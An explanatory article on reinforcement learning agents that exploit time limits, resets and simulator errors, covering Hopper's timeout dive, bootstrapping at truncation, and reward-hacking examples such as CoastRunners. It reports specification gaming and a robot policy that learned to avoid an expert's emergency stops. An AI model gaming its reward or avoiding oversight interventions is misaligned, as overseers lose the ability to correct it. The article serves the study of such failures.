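# Reinforcement learning agents that exploit time limits, resets and simulator errors

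## Episodes, resets and simulators

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Researchers do much of this training in simulators, where a robot can fall over many times without breaking and a game can run faster than a human could play it. Agents are known to learn behaviour that earns reward in the simulator but has little to do with the task their designers had in mind. Some save a risky move for the last instant before the software stops the run, some lose a life on purpose to replay a profitable level, and some cross the floor by exploiting an error in the physics code. People sometimes describe such agents as having seen through their training. Whether that description fits any of them depends on what information the agent receives and how its behaviour changes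 when someone alters the setup.

### A robot that learns to hop

Gymnasium, an open-source library of training environments, includes a robot that learns to hop. According to *Hopper*, a reference page by the Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, the robot is a two-dimensional, one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, joined by three hinges. At every step the agent receives an observation of eleven numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. By default, the observation includes neither the distance travelled nor the number of steps so far. The agent returns an action, three numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at the hinges. MuJoCo, a physics engine that computes how bodies move and collide, then advances the figure by 0.008 seconds, and the agent receives the next observation.

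Every step also produces a reward. The hopper earns 1 point for being "healthy" (roughly upright), plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a thousandth of the sum of the squared torques. A hopper moving at 2 metres per second with all three hinges at full torque therefore earns 1 + 2 − 0.003 = 2.997 for that step, while one standing still earns about 1.

The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. Training looks for a policy with a high return, the sum of the rewards from some step t onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes it as

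Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

and so on up to the last reward of the run. Here r is the reward at a step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and after 17 steps 0.84, so the agent does better to reach it sooner. Murphy also gives a second way to read γ: it amounts to assuming a chance of 1 − γ that everything ends at the next step. A γ of 0.99 then corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, which for the hopper is less than a second.

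An episode is one run from a start to an end. The hopper begins each episode upright, with its torso 1.25 metres high and a tiny random disturbance in each position and velocity. When the episode ends, the software performs a reset, which puts the hopper in a new start state, and the agent typically also clears any memory it has. Training consists of many episodes in a row.

### The simulator and the software around it

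An episode of hopping can end in two ways. If the torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), the robot has fallen and the episode terminates. If the robot is still up at the time limit of 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, the software stops the episode, which is called truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper that presents the library, distinguishes termination, which depends on the state the task has reached, from truncation, which depends on elapsed time.

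Gymnasium keeps the time limit outside the simulated environment. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.time_limit* contains a wrapper, a few dozen lines long, that sets a counter to zero at each reset, passes every action through to the environment, adds one to the counter, and raises a "truncated" signal once the counter reaches the limit. The physics engine does not contain this counter, so the hopper's floor, joints and gravity work the same way at step 1,000 as at step 999.

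A third layer, the code that computes the reward, checks for falls and chooses the start state, sits between the physics engine and the counter, and it can also contain mistakes. Through version 4, the hopper environment gave the agent its one-point reward for being healthy at every step, even when it wasn't healthy. The developers fixed this in version 5. By default a fall ends the episode, so the mistake added at most one undeserved point per episode. A simulator error, broadly defined as any departure of the simulated world from what its designers intended, can therefore come from the physics or from this code.

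The difference between termination and truncation affects what an agent learns because most learning algorithms rely on bootstrapping. They estimate a state's value (the expected return from there on) as the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. After a fall, there is no further reward, so the estimate should be the reward alone. After a timeout, the robot would have kept hopping and collecting reward, so the next state's value should still be included. Leaving it out trains the hopper as if no reward could follow the eight-second limit. Many programmers made this mistake. Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, used to report both endings with a single signal, "done", and recorded the cause in a separate field. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four search results for a tutorial on one popular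 algorithm in July 2022 treated the two endings correctly.

A time limit can be part of the task or just a point where the experimenters cut the episode short. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car in a race with a fixed number of laps. If the race really ends at the finish line, crashing in the next bend would not matter, so a good policy accepts that risk. If the experimenters merely stop the episode there, the car should drive as if more laps were coming. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* counts a limit that belongs to the task as termination, and requires the observation to include the remaining time in that case. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction and calls an agent that receives the remaining time as an input time-aware. The hopper that learned to throw itself forward just before the timeout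 was time-aware.

### What the algorithm learns from, and what the policy receives

"The agent" can mean either the learning algorithm or the policy, and much confusion about exploits comes from conflating them. The learning algorithm uses observations, actions and rewards from all the training episodes to adjust the policy's parameters (the network's weights). After training, the policy maps inputs to actions within a single episode, with its parameters fixed. Murphy distinguishes the two by time scale, since the agent's internal state changes at every step and its parameters change more slowly.

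The hopper's training algorithm has a record of thousands of falls and of the reward from each attempt. The trained policy receives only eleven numbers as input, none of which is a reward or indicates that there were past episodes.

Now suppose that the simulator handles contact between foot and floor slightly wrongly, and that an early hopper stumbles at random in a way that shoots it forward. The return of that episode is high, so the algorithm makes the stumble a little more probable. The next batch of episodes contains more such stumbles, and the algorithm strengthens them again. After enough rounds the hopper does nothing else. No part of this process had to compute that the contact physics was wrong. The search found the error in the sense in which water finds a crack, and the policy that came out of the search is a set of movements that happen to work. (A policy may still contain more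 than that. Training on varied episodes can produce networks that work things out within an episode. The point is only that the existence of an exploit is no evidence of it.)

Apart from random choice, a policy's actions can depend only on its observations and its memory. A feedforward policy has no memory, so it chooses each action with the same probability whenever the eleven numbers it observes are the same, whether at step 10 or step 990. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game of two states. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap that gives a reward of -1 for every further step. The best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump. An agent that receives the remaining time can learn this, but one without memory or a clock cannot, because every moment in state A looks the same to it. The best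 it can do is never jump.

The limit is hard to apply because observations often contain more than the designers intended. Pardo and colleagues note that forward distance can stand in for elapsed time, and that a short stack of past observations or a recurrent network (one that carries memory from step to step) may supply some of the missing information. An agent can also store information in its environment. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent can often encode information in its position more easily than it can hold it in internal memory, and that an observer cannot tell which it is doing without intervening. They test for this by changing the suspected part of the environment halfway through an episode. If the agent stored its information there, its behaviour goes wrong.

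### Specification gaming

These failures are examples of specification gaming, also called reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such failures to the specification rather than the algorithm, and they take the specification to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward.

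*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in AI systems, including successes, divides its reward-hacking cases the same way. In some, the reward is a poor stand-in for the goal. For instance, agents trained on the score in the dungeon game NetHack stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards the end of the game. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". In other cases, the reward may be sensible, but bugs or omissions in the environment let the agent get round the challenge.

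A rough way to sort cases is to ask whether the behaviour would still be rewarded in a simulator with correct physics and no artificial stops or restarts. The flipped block and the camping would be, so the reward is at fault in those cases. Behaviour that depends on a time limit, a reset or a simulator error would not be, and it makes up the part of specification gaming that concerns the training setup. Dharna and colleagues rightly call the boundary fuzzy. Their best-known case is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners that circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets, and scored about 20 percent higher than human players. The reward for targets was at fault, but the behaviour also depended on the targets reappearing and on the boat having a lagoon to turn in.

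Whether a behavior counts as gaming depends on what the designers wanted. A last-second lunge is the right answer if the task is to get as far as possible in eight seconds, but a failure if the task is to learn to hop. Krakovna and colleagues make the related point that, for someone testing learning algorithms, a clever loophole is a sign that the algorithm is good.

### Four readings of an exploit

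Watching an agent exploit its setup does not reveal what its behaviour depends on. Déletang and colleagues demonstrated this with two recurrent agents in a T-shaped maze, where a reward pill lay at the end of the left or right corridor. During agent A's training, the type of floor (grass or sand) always matched the side of the pill, while agent B trained on every combination. In mazes with agent A's pairing of floor and pill, both agents went left with an estimated probability of 0.996 when the pill was on the left. When the experimenters varied the pill's position independently of the floor, agent B went left for a pill on the left just as reliably as before. Agent A did so with probability 0.536, close to chance, because it had learned to go by the floor.

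The same method applies to exploits, such as a hypothetical hopper that throws itself forward at the end of its eight-second episode, or one that slides along by using a fault in the contact physics. Four interpretations are possible, and they differ in how much the agent has to represent.

On the first reading, the exploit is a fixed habit that doesn't depend on current information about the setup, so the sliding hopper would slide in any setup. On the second, the agent follows an observable cue that correlates with a feature of the setup. If the hopper's observation includes its distance, and hoppers in training cover about 20 metres in eight seconds, a policy that lunges at 20 metres will appear to keep time. A time-aware agent also belongs here, because its cue is a clock. On the third, the agent tracks a hidden variable by keeping an estimate of something the observation does not show,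 such as the number of steps so far or the friction of this episode's floor. The ideal version is what Murphy calls a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden state given everything observed so far. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, and a recurrent network can at best learn an approximation. On the fourth, the agent has a model of the training process. It represents the fact that something is selecting or updating its behaviour, and by what rule, and this can guide its actions in new situations.

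The readings make different predictions about four interventions, all of them on a trained policy with its parameters fixed.

| Reading | Time limit changed | Cue moved | Error repaired | Selection rule changed, with notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | No change | No change | Same movements, which no longer pay | No change |
| Cue-following | Follows the new limit only if the cue does | Behaviour moves with the cue | Continues wherever the cue appears | No change, unless training tied the notice to reward |
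| Tracking a hidden variable | Old timing, unless the observations carry evidence of the new limit | Little change, unless the estimate relies on that cue | Can stop within the episode, if training varied the error | No change, unless training tied the notice to reward |
| Model of the training process | New timing once the agent has evidence of the change | Can discount a cue that it has reason to think misleading | Can stop once the agent has evidence of the repair | Behaviour changes to fit the new rule |

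Some of these tests are weaker than they look. For example, halving the time limit without telling the agent doesn't distinguish a hopper that lunges at 20 metres from one that counts steps, because both keep hopping past the point where a lunge would have increased their reward. Starting the robot at the 10-metre mark does distinguish them, since the hopper that tracks distance then lunges after about four seconds, while the one that counts steps still waits for eight. An experimenter with access to the network can also copy the memory from step 900 into a hopper at step 100. This should make the hopper lunge earlier if it relies on a count in memory, and have little effect if it relies on distance.

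Repairing a simulator error may also disrupt the ordinary skills of a policy that was never trained on the corrected physics. If a hopper stops sliding and falls over after the repair, this does not show that it detected the change. A fair comparison needs to test a second policy that does not use the exploit under the same repair.

Changing the selection rule is the only one of the four tests that directly targets a model of training, and it is the hardest to run. Suppose the trainers announce that they will now keep the policies that travel least, and then do no further training. An agent that represents the selection rule and acts on that representation should change its behaviour before any reward under the new rule alters its parameters. But the agent has to receive the notice in a form it can use, and eleven numbers about a robot's body cannot convey it. Adding a twelfth input for the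 current rule is not enough by itself, because if training included both settings, the agent could have learned the correct response to each as one more cue. The notice has to describe a rule that training never paired with reward, and the agent has to be able to interpret it anyway. A policy without such an input might still hold facts about its training in its weights, but because no input varies with those facts, it would behave the same as a policy with a fixed habit.

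## A hopping robot that dives at the time limit

In 2018, Pardo and colleagues trained the hopper with a time limit of 300 steps, which is 2.4 seconds of simulated time. They compared two versions of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular algorithm that changes the policy a little at a time. The standard version received only the usual observation of the robot's body. The time-aware version also received the remaining time as one extra number, scaled to between −1 and 1. Both versions ran with the same ten random seeds.

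The time-aware hopper learned to hop until just before the time limit and then throw itself forward to gain extra distance, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The robot would generally have fallen if the simulation had continued. The standard hopper did not learn the dive. With a large discount factor its training became very unstable, and with γ = 1 it learned to stay in place and collect one point per step for being upright.

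### Why the dive pays

If only the first 300 steps count, the hopper earns the most by diving near the end. A lunge briefly raises its forward speed, but then it falls and earns nothing more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steady hopping earns 3 points a step and a dive earns 4 points a step for 30 steps before the robot falls. With 200 steps left, diving earns 120 points and hopping earns 600. With 30 steps left, diving still earns 120 points, but hopping earns only 90. The two are equal with 40 steps left, and the best time to start the dive is with 30 steps left.

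Engineers and mathematicians call this a finite-horizon problem and solve it by working backwards. At the last step only the immediate reward counts, so the best action is the one that earns the most, even if it leaves the robot in a bad position. At the step before, the best action maximizes the immediate reward plus the most that can still be earned at the last step, and so on back to the start. The solution gives the best action for each combination of posture and remaining steps. Far from the limit, one more or one fewer step hardly matters, so a hopper can move the same way for most of the episode and change only near the end. Pardo and colleagues point out that it was well established in dynamic programming and optimal control that the best action can depend on the time left. Harada had made the same point in reinforcement learning in 1997, but researchers had largely overlooked it.

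The two-state game described earlier, which Pardo and colleagues call the Last Moment problem, shows what a policy loses when it cannot observe the remaining time. The agent earns nothing while it waits in state A, then gets 1 point for jumping into a trap where it loses 1 point a step. In a three-step episode, jumping with three steps left returns 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, jumping with two left returns 0, and jumping with one left returns 1.

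Now let an agent with no clock and no memory jump with probability p whenever it finds itself in A. It jumps at the first step with probability p, at the second with probability (1 − p)p, and at the third with probability (1 − p)²p. Its expected return is

−1 · p + 0 · (1 − p)p + 1 · (1 − p)²p = p((1 − p)² − 1).

The bracket is never positive, so the best choice is p = 0, which returns 0. An agent that jumps half the time loses 0.375 on average. Pardo and colleagues write that staying in place is the best feasible policy whenever the episode has more than one step. This is slightly too strong, because with two steps the same calculation gives p(1 − p), and an agent that jumps half the time earns 0.25 on average. With three or more steps, their statement also holds for random policies.

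In another of their problems, the Queue of Cars, an agent adapts its risks to the time left. A car sits in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, which moves it forward half the time, or overtake, which moves it forward 80 percent of the time but causes a collision that ends the episode 10 percent of the time. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit and stays where it is in the remaining 10 percent of overtaking attempts. With one step left, it should overtake, because 0.8 is better than 0.5. With two steps left, it should queue first and overtake only if that fails, which gives a success probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Overtaking first, and again if necessary, gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. Time-aware PPO learned to choose well for each combination of position and remaining time. Standard PPO could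 only learn a fixed mixture of the two actions for each position, and it settled on different poor mixtures with different random seeds.

### What information the dive needs

The experimenters included the remaining time in the hopper's input, so neither the policy nor the training algorithm had to discover the time limit. The algorithm linked this input to a movement that increased the reward, just as it linked the angle of the ankle to the right moment to push off. Since the two versions of PPO differed only in that input, the comparison is good evidence that the dive depends on it.

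It is much weaker evidence about anything further inside the agent. A policy that represents the end of the episode and a policy that leans forward whenever one input nears the end of its range will behave identically as long as that input matches the time limit. Pardo and colleagues, who were studying how to learn well under time limits, report no run in which the two differed. Two tests would be easy to run on the trained hopper. One is to freeze the input at its starting value. A policy that follows the input should then hop past the limit without diving.

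The other is to double the limit to 600 steps and rescale the input to cover the same range. A hopper that used to dive when a tenth of its time remained, 30 steps before the end, would now dive 60 steps before the end, hit the ground with about 30 steps left, and lose the reward for those steps. A network without memory cannot avoid this, because it receives one reading at a time and so cannot detect that the clock is running at half speed.

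The dive therefore fits the cue-following interpretation unusually clearly. It is also doubtful that the dive counts as gaming, since Pardo and colleagues present it as an interesting way to reach the objective, in a part of their paper about tasks that really do last a fixed time.

### One posture, two values

Leaving out the clock harms more than the last few steps. Two situations that differ only in the remaining time look the same to the agent, although their values differ, a problem Pardo and colleagues call state aliasing. To the learning algorithm, the time limit seems to end episodes at random, and how often this seems to happen in a given state depends on the agent's behavior. With a limit of T steps, an agent that stays in its start state for the whole episode has 1 step in T end the episode there, while an agent that always leaves at once never has an episode end there.

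The trouble enters through the target, the number towards which the algorithm moves its estimate of a state's value after each step. Write r for the reward just received, s′ for the next state, v for the current estimate, and n for the number of steps that remained before the action. When the software treats the limit as an ordinary ending, the targets are

- without a clock: r at any ending, and r + γ v(s′) at every other step;
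- with a clock: r at any ending, and r + γ v(s′, n − 1) at every other step.

A hopper that earns a steady 3 points a step, with γ = 0.99, would have a value of 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300 if it could go on forever. An algorithm that has this estimate but doesn't observe the time remaining moves it towards 3 + 0.99 × 300 = 300 in the middle of an episode, and towards 3 at the limit, even for the same posture. The network can output only one value for that posture, so it settles on an average, which is about 226 if one step in 300 is a timeout. An algorithm that observes the time remaining can learn the correct value with n steps left, 300 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is 285 for 300 steps, 190 for 100 and 3 for one. In a pole-balancing task, Pardo and colleagues found that time-aware PPO quickly learned a value that declined as the limit approached, while standard PPO slowly learned a constant.

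In their Two-Goal gridworld, a wrong average spreads from cell to cell. An agent starts on a random square of a grid and has three steps. Reaching the top-right corner earns 50 points and the bottom-left corner earns 20. Each move loses 1 point, and staying put loses nothing. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of values for each action in each cell. With a separate table for every time step, the agent learned the best policy, which is to go to the closest goal if there is time and to stay put otherwise.

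With a single table, the cell next to the larger goal correctly comes out at 50 − 1 = 49. For cells further away, Pardo and colleagues reason that the agent may have one, two or three steps left when it gets there. In two cases out of three the algorithm adds the value of the neighbouring cell, and in the third the episode ends and it adds nothing. This gives

v(s) = ⅔ (−1 + 0.99 v(best neighbour)) + ⅓ (−1),

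or −1 + 0.66 times the value of the best neighbour. The value of a cell two moves from the larger goal is then about 31, three moves away about 20, and four moves away about 12. But no agent can cover four moves in three steps, so the true value of the last cell is 0, from standing still. The agent heads for the closest goal even when it can't get there, and pays for the moves. Cells nearer by are wrong in the other direction. From three moves away with three steps left, the goal is reachable and the position is worth about 46, not 20.

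Algorithms that learn from complete episode returns, without bootstrapping, do not spread values in this way to cells out of reach. But they still have only one action for each state, so they cannot solve the Last Moment problem either.

In their larger test, also from 2018, Pardo and colleagues compared time-aware and standard PPO on 19 simulated control tasks, all with a limit of 1,000 steps except one with 50. With γ = 0.99, the two versions often performed about equally well at first, but standard PPO then stopped improving on tasks such as the two-legged walker and the humanoid. Their explanation is that a poor agent falls long before the limit, so it rarely times out. As it improves, it times out more often, and the conflicting targets begin to matter. With γ = 1, the conflict is much larger because a posture's value can differ by the whole remaining reward, and standard PPO often diverged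 drastically.

The final dive may explain part of the time-aware agents' advantage, because it earns points that an agent that can't see the time remaining cannot. In the invented example above, the dive adds 30 points to an episode worth 3,000, so cleaner learning probably matters more in the longer tasks. The paper gives learning curves for each task but doesn't separate the two effects.

### Learning to hop past the limit

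A clock suits a task that lasts a fixed time. For a robot that is supposed to keep hopping, Pardo and colleagues leave out the clock and also bootstrap at timeouts, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping. The target is then r after a fall and r + γ v(s′) at every other step. The hopper in the example gets a target of 300 both in mid-episode and at the limit, so the targets no longer conflict.

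The robot also no longer gains by diving. If it dives at the last step, it loses the whole estimated value of carrying on, just as it would in the middle of the episode. The software still resets the robot at the time limit, but no reward depends on when the reset happens.

To test partial-episode bootstrapping, the researchers removed the wrapper that reported timeouts as endings and changed PPO to include the value of the last state whenever a reset came without a fall. A hopper and a two-legged walker trained on short episodes, then ran for up to a million steps. The method did significantly better than standard PPO on both. In the best-known result, the hopper learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. The paper gives the length of its training episodes as 200 steps in the introduction and 300 in the description of the experiment. By either figure,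 it hopped for thousands of times longer than any episode it trained on.

They also built a task with no natural end, in which a ball pushes a cube to a target and the target then moves. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than the standard one.

A third experiment concerned replay buffers, which store past steps for many algorithms to reuse. Zhang and Sutton reported in 2017 that learning in a simple grid got much worse as the buffer grew. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result, then found that bootstrapping at timeouts made learning much faster and almost independent of the buffer's size. They again attribute the problem to timeouts that look like part of the world. Where timeouts occur depends on how the agent was behaving at the time, so old records mislead an agent that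 now behaves differently.

Bootstrapping works only if the estimate at the cut-off is reliable. An agent that always starts in the same place and stops after 50 steps may never visit much of its environment, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the start states.

### A dive without a deadline

A hopper can also learn to dive when the time limit does not affect its reward. In *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) trained the hopper on a continuing task, without episodes. A fall still returned the robot to a standing posture at the start, but the algorithm recorded this as an ordinary step from the posture before the fall to the new standing posture. The training data did not include resets at the time limit.

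After a million steps, most runs had a higher average reward per step than ordinary training produced. Yet the hopper collected less than 1,000 points between resets, while a hopper that stands still for a full episode collects about 1,000. Farrahi and Mahmood trace this to the reward function. Diving is faster than hopping, so the robot could maximize its average reward by repeatedly diving, falling and being stood up again. When they removed the constant point per step and subtracted 500 points for each fall, the continuing version did as well as the ordinary one on the usual measure.

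Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, found a milder form of the same behavior. They removed the time limit but kept the reset after a fall, with a 10-point penalty. On the hopper, policies trained this way with PPO fell about 65 times in 10,000 steps and earned 3.95 points a step. Policies trained on ordinary episodes fell about 21 times and earned 3.69 points a step. The difference in reward is small, but the same pattern appeared in most combinations of task and algorithm. In a further test, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 points cut PPO's falls on the hopper from 64 to 42 and slightly increased the reward per step, excluding the penalty.

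These results help interpret the dive, because a video of a hopper throwing itself forward doesn't show whether it is responding to the time limit or to how little reward it loses by falling. That depends on how the training algorithm treats runs that end at the time limit and runs that end in a fall.

| Training arrangement | Target at the time limit | Target at a fall | What the hopper learned |
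|---|---|---|---|
| Clock in the input, limit treated as an end | r | r | Hops, then dives just before the limit |
| No clock, limit treated as an end | r | r | No dive; unstable learning at large γ, standing still at γ = 1 |
| No clock, bootstrapping at the limit | r + γ v(s′) | r | Hops far past the training limit |
| No episodes, fall followed by a fresh start | No special target | r plus the discounted value of the standing start, less a running average of the reward | Dives, falls and starts again, unless a fall carries a large penalty |

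### How software records the end of an episode

The Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* for the old Gym library call most deep reinforcement learning implementations incorrect because "done" does not mean termination. The mistake was to multiply the value of the next state by (1 − done). The Farama Foundation's tutorial on time limits multiplies it by (1 − terminated) instead. Since version 0.26, the library has returned termination and truncation as separate signals, so the correct version is just as easy to write.

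The algorithm needs the episode's last observation as well as the separate signals, because it has to estimate that observation's value. Training code usually runs many copies of the environment at once and resets each copy automatically when its episode ends. If the reset happens in the same step, the returned observation belongs to the next episode. An algorithm that bootstraps from it will use the value of the new standing start instead of the value of the posture the hopper had reached at the limit. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium v1.0* announcement describes a change that avoids this, in which the environment returns the true last observation, then resets on the next call and ignores that call's action. The Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* on automatic resets also covers a mode that resets in the same step and stores the last observation in a separate field. Programmers who choose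 not to bootstrap at timeouts can ignore the field, but their value estimates will contain an error.

Libraries written in JAX, a system for running numerical code on graphics processors, have a further difficulty because the shape of everything a function returns must be fixed in advance. An environment therefore cannot send an extra observation only when an episode ends. *The Sharp Bits*, part of the documentation for the JAX library gxm, says that the only correct solution is to return the true observation at every step, and that most JAX environment libraries do not account for truncation at all. gxm also offers a wrapper that saves memory by treating truncation as termination.

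Others have moved towards Gymnasium's convention. *Jaxnasium* (2026) presents a JAX library that returns separate signals for termination and truncation and keeps the last observation for bootstrapping. It reports that Gymnax, an earlier JAX library, has also separated the signals since version 1.0. *rl-triton* (2026), which presents fast GPU code for the same calculations, uses a next-state value of zero at termination and a supplied estimate at truncation. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (early 2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true endings, as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

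### Errors that leave no mark on the learning curve

Better conventions do not prevent mistakes in the code that connects an environment to its training program. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) ran the two in separate processes and deliberately corrupted the messages between them. One fault reported time limits as terminations. They tested it on a pendulum swing-up task with one message, 1 percent of messages or all messages altered, using three random seeds for each. They then applied two checks of the kind researchers rely on: whether the return had risen enough during training, and whether the final return lay within the normal spread of ten fault-free runs. Neither check caught the fault in any run, even when every time limit was misreported. In every run, however, the final network weights differed from those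 of the fault-free run, and a step-by-step comparison of records kept on both sides found the fault.

For the pendulum, this mistake seems to do little harm even when nobody notices it. Across all the kinds of fault that Gou and Lu tried there, 255 runs passed both checks, and only 5 of those produced policies that scored clearly worse in a clean environment. They warn that this may not hold for long tasks, rare rewards or real robots, and all their runs used one implementation of PPO. The 2018 hoppers show that the same mistake can ruin the result on another task. A good learning curve therefore doesn't show whether the code handles time limits correctly.

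Gou and Lu also list faults that others had found in published libraries. In SuperSuit, a set of wrappers for multi-agent environments, data from the reset overwrote the episode's last observation, which bootstrapping needs.

Robotics researchers have met the same error when evaluating policies from recorded attempts. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) calls it truncation bias. If an arm is still making progress when the operators stop the attempt, a naive calculation treats the attempt as one that would never have reached the goal and undervalues every state along the way. The proposed method instead uses estimates learned from other attempts, which raises the states' values to match the arm's progress.

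Another remedy is to keep running the simulation past the limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) derives how many extra steps are needed. If no step can earn more than r_max, then stopping m steps after the limit leaves out at most r_max · γᵐ / (1 − γ). For a hopper that earns at most 3 points a step with γ = 0.99, keeping the error below 1 point requires 568 extra steps. That is a lot of extra simulation when training episodes are only 300 steps long, and bootstrapping avoids it if the value estimates are good.

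### Limits that shape agents without a clock

Agents without a clock often do quite well under time limits, and the reasons Pardo and colleagues give for this also explain how such agents can come to depend on the limit. In some tasks, the limit is so long that agents hardly ever reach it, as with the usual five minutes in Atari games, or the discount factor is small enough to hide the confusion the limit causes. In others, the agent seldom sees the same state at two different times, or something it observes correlates with elapsed time, as distance did for the imagined hopper that lunges at 20 metres.

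The hopper's standard observation leaves out the distance travelled, which fits with the clockless version's failure to learn the dive. The robot's state gives a little information about time at the start, as it works up to speed from near standstill, but once it settles into a rhythm, each hop looks like the one before. An agent with memory could count the hops or keep time in some other way. Pardo and colleagues note that in a task with a fixed start and no randomness, a policy can ignore the state and act on time alone, which amounts to replaying a memorized sequence of actions.

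The time limit can also affect a policy that has no information about time, because it changes the targets from which the algorithm learns. Because the three-step limit distorted the values it learned in training, the gridworld agent with a single table walks towards a goal it cannot reach.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a case in which an expert watched a robot policy during fine-tuning and triggered an emergency stop when it went wrong. When the training code recorded these stops as terminations, the policy learned to avoid them even though the added reward was zero at every step, and its success rate at the task collapsed. Being stopped meant losing all further reward from the original task, and that loss outweighed everything else. The remedy was to record the stops as truncations and keep the value of the next state in the calculation.

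A policy shaped in this way carries the effect of the stopping rule in its weights, as a fixed habit.

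## How agents without a clock keep time

The hoppers that Pardo and colleagues trained without a clock had no memory and almost nothing in their observations by which to time a dive. To act on a time limit that its observations leave out, a policy needs some quantity that changes regularly from the reset onwards. It can keep that quantity in memory, or in the world if its observations show it. A hopper without memory could, for instance, speed up very slightly with every hop and dive on reaching a certain speed. The limit must also be predictable, so that one value of the quantity marks the end, and acting at the right moment must bring more reward than acting at the wrong one.

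Researchers have found both ways of keeping time in trained agents, though not in hoppers. They used tasks from psychology that test how people and animals judge durations, an ability known as interval timing.

### Reproducing an interval

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) tested an agent in a simulated laboratory, where it looks at a screen and can shift its gaze only in small steps. The agent fixes its gaze on a cross in the centre, and a target appears elsewhere. A red cue flashes, followed 10 to 100 frames later (about 0.17 to 1.7 seconds) by a yellow one. The agent must then wait the same length of time before looking at the target. At first the software usually accepts a wait within 20 frames of the interval, but after two successes with that interval the wait must be within 12 frames.

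The experiment compared two agents that processed the picture in the same way. One had a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a common type of recurrent network, with 128 units. The other had a feedforward network of the same width, so it saw only the current frame, which showed no trace of a flash that had ended.

Both agents learned the task. The recurrent agent was nearly perfect, and it also reproduced intervals it had never trained on, some outside the training range, so it had not simply memorized ten durations. The feedforward agent learned more slowly, and its responses varied more. It made the shortest intervals too long and the longest ones too short, and it did worse on untrained intervals.

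To see how the recurrent agent kept time, Deverett and colleagues reduced the activity of its memory units to a single curve, the combination of units that varied most. The curve rose steadily after the red cue, began to fall at the yellow cue, and took as long to return to its starting value as it had taken to rise. When the interval between the cues was longer, the curve fell from a higher point and so took longer to return.

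### A path across the screen

The feedforward agent kept time by moving its gaze. After the red cue, its gaze followed much the same path in every trial. At the yellow cue, it switched to another path, which led to the target. The longer the interval between the cues, the further the gaze had travelled when the yellow cue came, and the longer it then took to reach the target.

A made-up example shows why this needs no memory. Suppose the gaze starts at the left end of the bottom row of a grid and moves right one point per frame. When the yellow cue flashes, it steps up a row and moves back left at the same speed towards the target, which lies at the left end of the upper row. If the cue comes after 40 frames, the way back also takes 40 frames. The policy only has to move right in the bottom row, step up at the cue, and move left in the upper row. The gaze's column stores the count, and its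 row shows whether the yellow cue has come. The recurrent agent does the same calculation in its memory units.

Deverett and colleagues call the strategy "autostigmergy". Stigmergy is a biologist's term for coordination through marks left in the environment, as when ants follow other ants' trails. Here the agent leaves the mark for itself. The researchers point to a parallel in rats, which learned to time an interval by developing a fixed routine of movements that lasted as long as the interval.

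If we recorded only when each agent's gaze reached the target, both agents would appear to match the interval, one a little less accurately. In terms of the four readings of an exploit, the recurrent agent tracks a hidden variable, while the feedforward agent follows a cue, its own gaze position, which its earlier actions have made correlate with time. The feedforward agent's errors looked human, and a psychological model developed for people and monkeys fitted them fairly well. That is weak evidence about the mechanism, because such models can fit the same data in several ways.

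When Deverett and colleagues trained the agents on 10-step stretches of experience instead of 100-step ones, the feedforward agent did much worse but the recurrent agent did not. A recurrent agent whose recurrent network kept its random initial weights, so that only the layers around it learned, did as well as the ordinary one. An untrained recurrent network seems to respond to a flash with activity that keeps changing long enough for the other layers to learn to read the elapsed time from it.

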